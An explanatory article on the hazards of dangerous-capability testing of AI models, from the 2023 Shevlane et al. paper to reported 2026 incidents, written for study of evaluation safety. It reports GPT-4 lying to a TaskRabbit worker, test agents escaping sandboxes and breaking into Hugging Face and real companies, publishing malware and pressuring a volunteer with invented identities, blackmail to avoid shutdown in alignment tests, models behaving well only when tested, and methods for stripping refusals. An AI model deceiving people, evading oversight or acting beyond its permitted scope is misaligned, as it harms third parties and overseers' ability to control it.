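# The hazards of running dangerous-capability evaluations, from Shevlane et al. (2023) to 2026

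## What hazards did Shevlane and colleagues see in the tests they proposed?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a person through making a weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release and with what protections. The tests carry risks of their own. To learn whether a model can attack a computer system, someone has to let it try, and a successful trial leaves a record of how to carry out the attack. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for such testing and, near the end of the paper, described four hazards that come with it.

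### How the tests work

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. A model's ability to do harm doesn't always match its inclination. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, illustrates this by noting that one model may obediently help a malicious user do damage, while another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful.

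A model's ability is hard to measure because its first answer may be well below its best. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. Testers therefore work to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or tasks. According to one developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the purpose is to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities". The review gave that developer only half marks on this point because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

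Released models have safeguards that keep them from helping with harm, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, but these can also hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to write attack code, the tester still does not know whether it could have written it, and a user who later gets around the safeguards will be the first to find out. OpenAI (2025), reporting on a joint exercise with Anthropic, described relaxing some safeguards as common practice in dangerous-capability evaluations. Some researchers go further and use a "helpful-only" model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one such version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by removing safety-related questions and refusals from its training data and then training it to answer every query.

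The model under test may be both stronger and less restrained than any model the public can use. Testers keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from acting on real systems. The isolation can fail, as it did in an OpenAI cybersecurity test that the company disclosed in July 2026.

### The 2023 paper

The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal, and several research organisations. One of these was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4 before its wide release. In the announcement, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (25 May 2023), Shevlane (2023) gave the aim as identifying new capabilities and risks as early as possible.

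Shevlane and colleagues wrote about extreme risks, by which they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment, earn money and buy computing power to run other AI systems. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers would then use the test results to help decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to secure the system.

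Shevlane and colleagues separated the hazards of evaluation from its limitations, which are the reasons a test may miss a danger. They listed six limitations, though they announced five. Harm may depend on circumstances outside the model, and nobody can foresee every route to a catastrophe. A model may have abilities that no one has found yet, or may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones give no warning of them. Few outside auditors existed in 2023, and decision-makers may place too much faith in a good result. In a later example of a missed danger, one system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

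Hazards are harms that come from running a test or reporting its result, and they can occur even when the result is accurate. The obvious ways to fix the tests' limitations tend to make these hazards worse. Trying harder to elicit a model's hidden abilities uncovers more of them but also produces better methods for eliciting them, and a more realistic test brings the model closer to real people and machines.

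The first risk Shevlane and colleagues listed was that testers could advance or spread the capabilities they were looking for. Results, test datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models could all be useful to someone with bad intentions. The authors compared the more inventive work of training dangerous models to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study them.

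### Competitive pressures

Evaluation results can also reveal that a better product is coming. If a developer shares them before release, competitors may rush to catch up and spend less time making their own products safe. Even results that cover only dangerous abilities can reveal this, because those abilities often rise with general ability. For example, a model that has become much better at finding software flaws has probably become a better programmer too.

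This sits awkwardly with the authors' own advice. Elsewhere in the paper they asked developers to report concerning results to one another, to regulators and to other third parties, so that nobody else trains a risky system in ignorance. Such a warning is more useful the more detail it contains, and so is a tip-off. Their compromise was to rely more on alignment results, at least between developers, and they sketched a possible policy:

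- A developer promptly reports unexpected or important alignment problems to the others. It describes the model's training only in outline, unless more detail is absolutely necessary, in particular because a certain class of training methods is causing the problem.
- A developer reports when a model has passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The thresholds can be high, so that reports do not reveal fine gradations of progress, and further details wait until the model is deployed.

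Alignment results are sensible to share in this exchange, since a model's tendency to deceive users reveals little about how good the product is. The thresholds are a weaker protection. A high threshold means fewer reports, but competitors learn from each one that a rival has reached something new. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own risk framework. The disclosure was a useful warning to the public, but every competitor could also learn from it, before release, roughly how strong the model was.

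Some sharing has resembled the 2023 policy. In the joint exercise of summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their alignment evaluations on each other's models and published the findings. All the models were already public, so neither company learned about an unreleased product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in its *Progress Update* a confidential channel set up under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Member companies use it to exchange information about security flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern", with protection for intellectual property. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers a similar delay for government testers, in which the British and American AI institutes would share pre-release results with their foreign counterparts only after deployment. It warns that even then, disclosure without the developer's agreement could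 damage the institutes' relations with the companies.

There is little evidence on whether people become less careful when they learn that they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a simple race. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

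The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's taste for risk. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the effect of race position was just significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment also did not vary how much players knew about each other, so it cannot show what disclosure adds.

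A real case from 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Mythos, a model that can detect vulnerabilities in most software, so that they could fix them. OpenAI soon launched its own cybersecurity initiative in response, according to Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that it was a limited preview for vetted defenders. OpenAI responded quickly, but the episode is not evidence that it cut back on safety.

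Companies act as though such information matters. When the independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outside readers got the conclusions without most of the grounds for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing material "that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment concerned a company's research rather than a single model's abilities, but the trade-off is the one that Shevlane and colleagues described.

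There is also a case for more openness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He proposed that developers set common limits based partly on this number and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has caught up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own curve but noted drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Both men shared capability data to slow a race. The effect of sharing such data, which the 2023 paper treated mainly as a spur to rivals, depends on what those rivals have agreed to do with it.

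### Superficial improvements to safety

A test loses its value once a model has trained on it. Shevlane and colleagues feared that widely available safety tests would produce models with only superficially desirable behaviour. A developer can train a model on a test by accident, if someone has posted the test online and the developer collects it with other web data, or deliberately, to pass an outside audit.

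Shevlane and colleagues compared deliberately building a model to behave well only in tests to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only while they lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A developer can produce a similar model unintentionally, because training on test scenarios may teach it to behave well only in those scenarios.

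A model that has already seen the answers to a hacking test will score too high and look more dangerous than it is, while one that has seen the answers to an alignment test will look safer than it is. Shevlane et al. recommend keeping some tests private, or "held out", and making sure that they do not overlap too much with the data or tasks used in training. Overlap matters even when a test is secret, because a private test that closely resembles a public one measures much the same rehearsed behaviour. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability testing, also treats such contamination as a problem for any fixed bank of questions, and requires information about where the questions came from before a score can be read as a measure of capability.

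Anthropic researchers have since observed the effect in their own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used an alignment evaluation that places a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting the temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

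Training a model to act well in dilemmas like those in the original test did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures, even though the problem looked almost solved on the test itself. The researchers called such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". A different dataset, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data and did better on a broader assessment. A better score on the original test can therefore reflect either less misalignment in general or only better behavior in similar dilemmas, and another test is needed to tell which.

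The team also reported on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the synthetic scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is less controlled than the team's experiments, because the two models differ in other ways. The experiments used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have seen it by accident at that stage.

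Shevlane and colleagues also saw a slower version of the problem that does not require anyone to train on a test. They had advised developers not to continue training models that fail evaluations. Over many years, that advice selects for training methods whose models pass, and a model can pass because it is safe or because it behaves well only when tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tries 100 training methods. Eighty produce models that misbehave openly, 15 produce safe models and five produce models that behave well only when tested. Discarding the failures leaves 20 methods. The share producing safe models has risen from 15% to 75%, so the test was well worth running, but the share producing deceptive models has also risen, from 5% to 25%, and the same test cannot find them. The Anthropic experiments do not demonstrate this kind of selection, because a model with no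 concealed aims that learned too narrowly from its training could explain their result.

### Harm during a test, and the remedies on offer

The fourth hazard is that an evaluation can cause harm while it is under way. Testing often exposes a model to the outside world, as when ARC used GPT-4 to generate deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit. Shevlane and colleagues warned that, at the extreme, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model spreading. More ordinary harms include emotional distress to the crowdworkers who talk to the model.

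On prevention the paper is brief. In a list of qualities that a good set of evaluations should have, the last entry is "safe to implement": a test in a real-world setting "should not introduce unacceptable levels of risk". The authors did not define an unacceptable level. Their section on security is more concrete. It names insiders, outsiders and the model itself as possible sources of harm, and suggests these measures:

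- hiring or assigning people to attack the developer's own infrastructure in search of weaknesses
- intensive monitoring of the model's behaviour, with help from AI
- isolation, with tight control over the model's access to networks and tools
- a rapid way to disable the model's actions and its connections to other systems
- checks that nobody has tampered with the model or its infrastructure, including a rule that two people must authorise any change.

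Shevlane and colleagues wrote these measures for developing and deploying risky models in general, although most would also suit a test. For evaluations in particular, they asked only that the groups conducting them "establish safety protocols where necessary". They supplied no protocol, leaving testers to work out who should approve a risky test, when to stop one and what to tell the people the model contacts.

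## Can drawing out a dangerous capability create or spread it?

Shevlane and colleagues worried about evaluation results, test questions, elicitation techniques and trained models, some of which would help an attacker more directly than others. Anyone who obtained a model trained to assist with attacks could use it immediately, whereas a test score can't be used to carry out an attack.

### Results

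An evaluation result can show that a new kind of attack is possible, which could encourage investment in weapons programmes, hacking or digital repression. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the 1940s, when, by one account, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it could be built.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests the biological abilities of AI models, publishes all its scores on a public dashboard and has announced that leading models surpass its human-expert baselines, so another high score on the same tests now reveals little about what is possible. It may still help someone choose a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks 13 open models on a SecureBio test of molecular biology. Beam scored 48.5% and the best model 59.3%, while 33% is enough to beat the median expert. The questions cover routine laboratory knowledge, but a similar ranking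 on a more dangerous subject would show a bad actor which model to download.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) that reports on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It proposed sorting information into three tiers: what the public may see, what only trusted networks of experts may see, and what stays private. Testers often publish scores and comparisons but withhold the questions. SecureBio did this when it reported that an unreleased model had beaten every other model tested on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

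Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the practices of eight companies and found that the methods and results of many tests were very opaque, perhaps to avoid spreading hazardous information. This secrecy makes the tests harder to trust, because outsiders know little about how good they are. In cybersecurity, the American government has moved towards more secrecy. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace.

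### Test questions

A set of questions and answers that measures a dangerous capability can also train a model to have it. Testers can reduce this risk by removing the most sensitive questions or by restricting who sees them.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They argued that keeping such tests private was holding back research on defences, especially unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model. To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, they asked about its precursors, components and neighbouring topics. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.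 The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test.

Publishing the benchmark helped defenders. Li and colleagues used an unlearning method to cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers still use the benchmark to test unlearning, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). But in 2025 OpenAI included the biology and chemistry questions in the training data of a model it was deliberately making more dangerous, in a study described below. OpenAI's purpose was defensive, but anyone else could have used the published questions to train a dangerous model.

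SecureBio restricts access to the questions of its Virology Capabilities Test (2025), although it publishes the scores. According to notes for a SecureBio test of practical laboratory skills, that test also "will not be open access", and the organisation may publish all, part or none of it. Restricting access makes it harder to train models on the questions, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking their quality. By contrast, anyone can inspect the WMDP questions and point out bad ones.

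### Elicitation techniques

A prompt or training method that brings out a dangerous capability in one model may work on similar models. Shevlane and colleagues advised particular caution about sharing techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop.

Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the user supplied a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover them fully. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, even some locked with a different password. Keeping this technique secret would offer little protection, because the ability is already in the model and almost any competent attempt will find it. The technique was less reliable without good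 demonstrations, which may be unavailable when a model is more capable than the people demonstrating.

### Surfacing a capability or teaching it

Testers who fine-tune a model may discover a dangerous ability it already had, or they may create the danger by teaching it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference also matters for attackers, because a latent ability may take little data and computing power to bring out, while teaching a new one takes more information.

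Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and 50% after fine-tuning. The rise alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning gave the model new knowledge or drew out what it already had. Before fine-tuning, the model may have refused 60 of 100 questions and answered half of the other 40 correctly. Once it stops refusing, it can score 50% with the same knowledge. It may also have given correct answers at first in a format that the marking software rejected, or the training data may have included the test questions.

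Even without such complications, the average can hide two very different situations. In one, the original model has a 20% chance of answering any given question correctly. In the other, it always answers 20 questions correctly and never answers the remaining 80. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why this matters. Many training methods reward good answers while penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

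new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities that were already there. To go from 20% to 50%, the odds of a correct answer only need to rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. But if the old probability is zero, multiplying it has no effect, so a model that starts to answer the other 80 questions must have gained something from elsewhere, such as new information, a tool or a better way of searching for answers.

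A tester can therefore give the original model more attempts. With ten tries per question, a model that has a 20% chance each time will get about 89% of the questions right at least once, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. The model that never answers 80 of them correctly will stay at 20%. Repeated attempts work poorly as a test for multiple-choice questions, where guessing eventually succeeds, and for long tasks, where a model may need to get many unlikely steps right in a single attempt. Language models give almost every answer some tiny probability, so in practice "never" means not within a reasonable number of attempts.

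It would also help to train one copy of the model only to stop refusing, and to test every copy on fresh questions. The amount of training data is informative too. Donoway and colleagues measure how much generally useful information a model absorbs by adding up, over the training examples,

(error on the example just before training on it) − (average error of the finished model on new examples)

The researchers expect the information gained per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if training draws out an ability the model already has. If training teaches a new ability, the gain per example may rise at first, because the model has to see several pieces of a skill before it can use them together. Shuffling the answers in the training data should reduce the total information gained to about zero. The researchers report that experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, with models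 of up to 14 billion parameters, fit this pattern. Those models are small by current standards and the tasks were harmless, so it is unclear how well the method works for dangerous capabilities in leading models.

### OpenAI's deliberately dangerous models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that a determined attacker would modify the model before using it. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, they modified it themselves before an attacker could.

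They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made three modified versions. They trained the first only to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. The second, for biology, combined this training with practice in web browsing and with public, internal and synthetic datasets. They trained the third, for hacking, on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

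They then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
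| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Biology scores rose substantially. On the long-answer test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to removing refusals and to browsing. This suggests that much of it came from abilities the model already had or from the web, rather than from training on the specialised datasets.

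Training on hacking made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and its usual mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. This result quickly became outdated. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance.

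OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field. The company published the study and released the ordinary models but not the fine-tuned versions, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case, because their datasets were small, their tools were basic and they had not put back the hazardous documents filtered out of the original training data. They also had not fine-tuned the rival open models, so gpt-oss may add even less to the existing danger than the table suggests. But they warned that comparing each release only with the last one is not enough, since a series of small increases in capability could still produce a very dangerous model.

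Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a simpler version of this test before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. The company reported that the variants provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. It published this conclusion without scores, so readers cannot tell how close the comparison was. Testing models trained only to comply also doesn't show what an attacker with specialised data could achieve.

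### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished between applying off-the-shelf methods, such as ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model, and work that would itself be a research contribution, such as work an academic conference might accept. They compared the second kind of work to gain-of-function research, especially when the resulting model is highly capable and general-purpose, and suggested that it might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

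The gpt-oss study shows how hard this line is to apply. The researchers further trained an existing model with methods OpenAI already used, yet ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. The conference may have valued the paper's method for estimating risk rather than its method for producing a dangerous model. Novelty is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a well-funded company applying familiar methods to a very strong model could produce something more dangerous than an academic applying a new technique to a weak one.

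The argument behind the comparison has three premises:

- The training makes a model more dangerous.
- The model, or the method for making it, can leak.
- Testers cannot get the same knowledge more safely.

If the training adds danger and its products can leak, the test itself creates a risk. Testers can justify that risk only if they have no safer way to learn what they need to know.

Whether the training adds danger depends on the baseline. The biology version of gpt-oss was much more useful for harm than the released model, but mostly weaker than o3. The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because in biology the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what an attacker might achieve by tricking the public one. OpenAI can also monitor o3 and cut off a user, which it cannot do with a downloaded model.

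OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models and described its methods only in outline. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help that publishing this much gave attackers. The outline names several useful datasets and shows which approaches were a waste of effort, though a capable attacker could probably have worked out much of this. A leak of the models would be more serious, because nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

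The argument that there is no safer alternative to adversarial fine-tuning is strongest for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and that developers should treat tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers needs these tests less because it can control who fine-tunes the model. It can also start by testing a version trained only to comply, and add specialised training if the results leave real doubt.

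A common reply to the whole argument is that attackers can fine-tune open-weight models anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that malicious actors can remove these models' safeguards and optimise them for harm, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* says thousands of versions without safeguards are already available online. A tester who removes the refusals from a public model therefore adds very little danger. The reply is weaker for specialised training, because few attackers have OpenAI's methods, data and budget, and it does not apply to a model that nobody outside the company can download. OpenAI ran its tests before releasing gpt-oss. If the results had persuaded it to keep the model private, the testing would have produced dangerous versions that outsiders could not have made without first stealing the model.

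## What has happened when tests reached real people and systems?

Shevlane et al. (2023) warned that a test could cause harm while it was running, but they had only minor examples. Since then, researchers have tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, and in 2026 models undergoing hacking tests broke into real companies' systems.

### People who did not know about the test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC's evaluations team studied whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. One task required a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. A researcher operated the TaskRabbit website on GPT-4's behalf. A worker there asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide this and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker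 solved the puzzle. Nobody reported any loss to the worker, but the worker had no chance to refuse to take part in the test.

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write well over a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. They were measuring persuasion, one of the nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. For some replies, the researchers first had a model guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from old posts to tailor the argument to that person. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

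The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. The researchers replied that the study would not have worked if users had known about it, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university's ethics commission had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. Its advice was not binding. After the complaints, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the result, which never went through peer review.

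### How hacking tests work

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", on a target computer. The model has to break in and retrieve it, which proves that the attack worked. Testers usually let the model choose its method. Human security specialists train in the same way. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, built to resemble a real organisation's, and attacking it takes many steps. Testers often place a flag at the end of a range.

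Ranges contain realistic details because testers want to know what a model could do in a real attack. This realism also makes a model more likely to mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as agents, which use tools and take many steps without human direction. Their sandboxes were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Agents got past both restrictions, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software the sandboxes relied on, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

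According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to the company's technical report. Agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters as well. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

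Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until 20 July, after an alert about activity on its internal systems. That was 12 days after the agents reached the internet and nine days after they began compromising Hugging Face's servers.

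Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI listed them in its technical report:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
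- On 4 July agents put an internal service out of action. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, made repairs and let hacking tests resume on 7 July.

The leaders handling the July outage did not realise how significant the message board was. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run the software on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

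### Irregular and its customers

Irregular builds and runs security tests for several AI developers. In its tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the models didn't need to break out of anything. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the consequences:

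- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of company data. Anthropic later added that it had also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
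- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search on 23 July, and it had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

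Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but nobody was monitoring the run as it happened. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explained that such events are hard to spot because everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious. According to the company, they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

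Other Irregular customers, including OpenAI and Meta, were affected. OpenAI (2026) said one of its models had mistaken a real website for the fictional target, broken into it and used credentials it found.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

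In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. Mythos 5 also sent harmful files and messages to real people. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving the system, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI reported no earlier alert that staff had ignored. It had mistakenly kept an old judgement about the risk of internet access while the models became more capable, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test itself. AISI then searched its records for other cases, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted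 real developers in UK cyber test*.

### How often did it happen?

| Review | Runs with an incident | Runs examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates count different things and can't be used to compare how dangerous the tests were. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts, so few of its ten runs might have met Anthropic's standard. AISI's rate also comes from a single difficult challenge with the internet switched on, while Anthropic's covers many different tests in which a model could have obtained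 access.

The runs were not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six involved the same company. In AISI's test, agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online, and the one GPT-5.6 Sol run used a credential left by another developer's agent. Even the comparison between the two models in that test, where conditions were similar, is therefore less clear than the percentages make it look.

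The count of incidents also depends on how well the reviewers searched. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring about the total, but seven runs in 481 million is not a useful rate, because in many of those runs the model had no reason to attack anything.

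METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

### How the tests contributed

All three organisations had switched off safeguards. Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring it adds to released models, but the models kept their safety training. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

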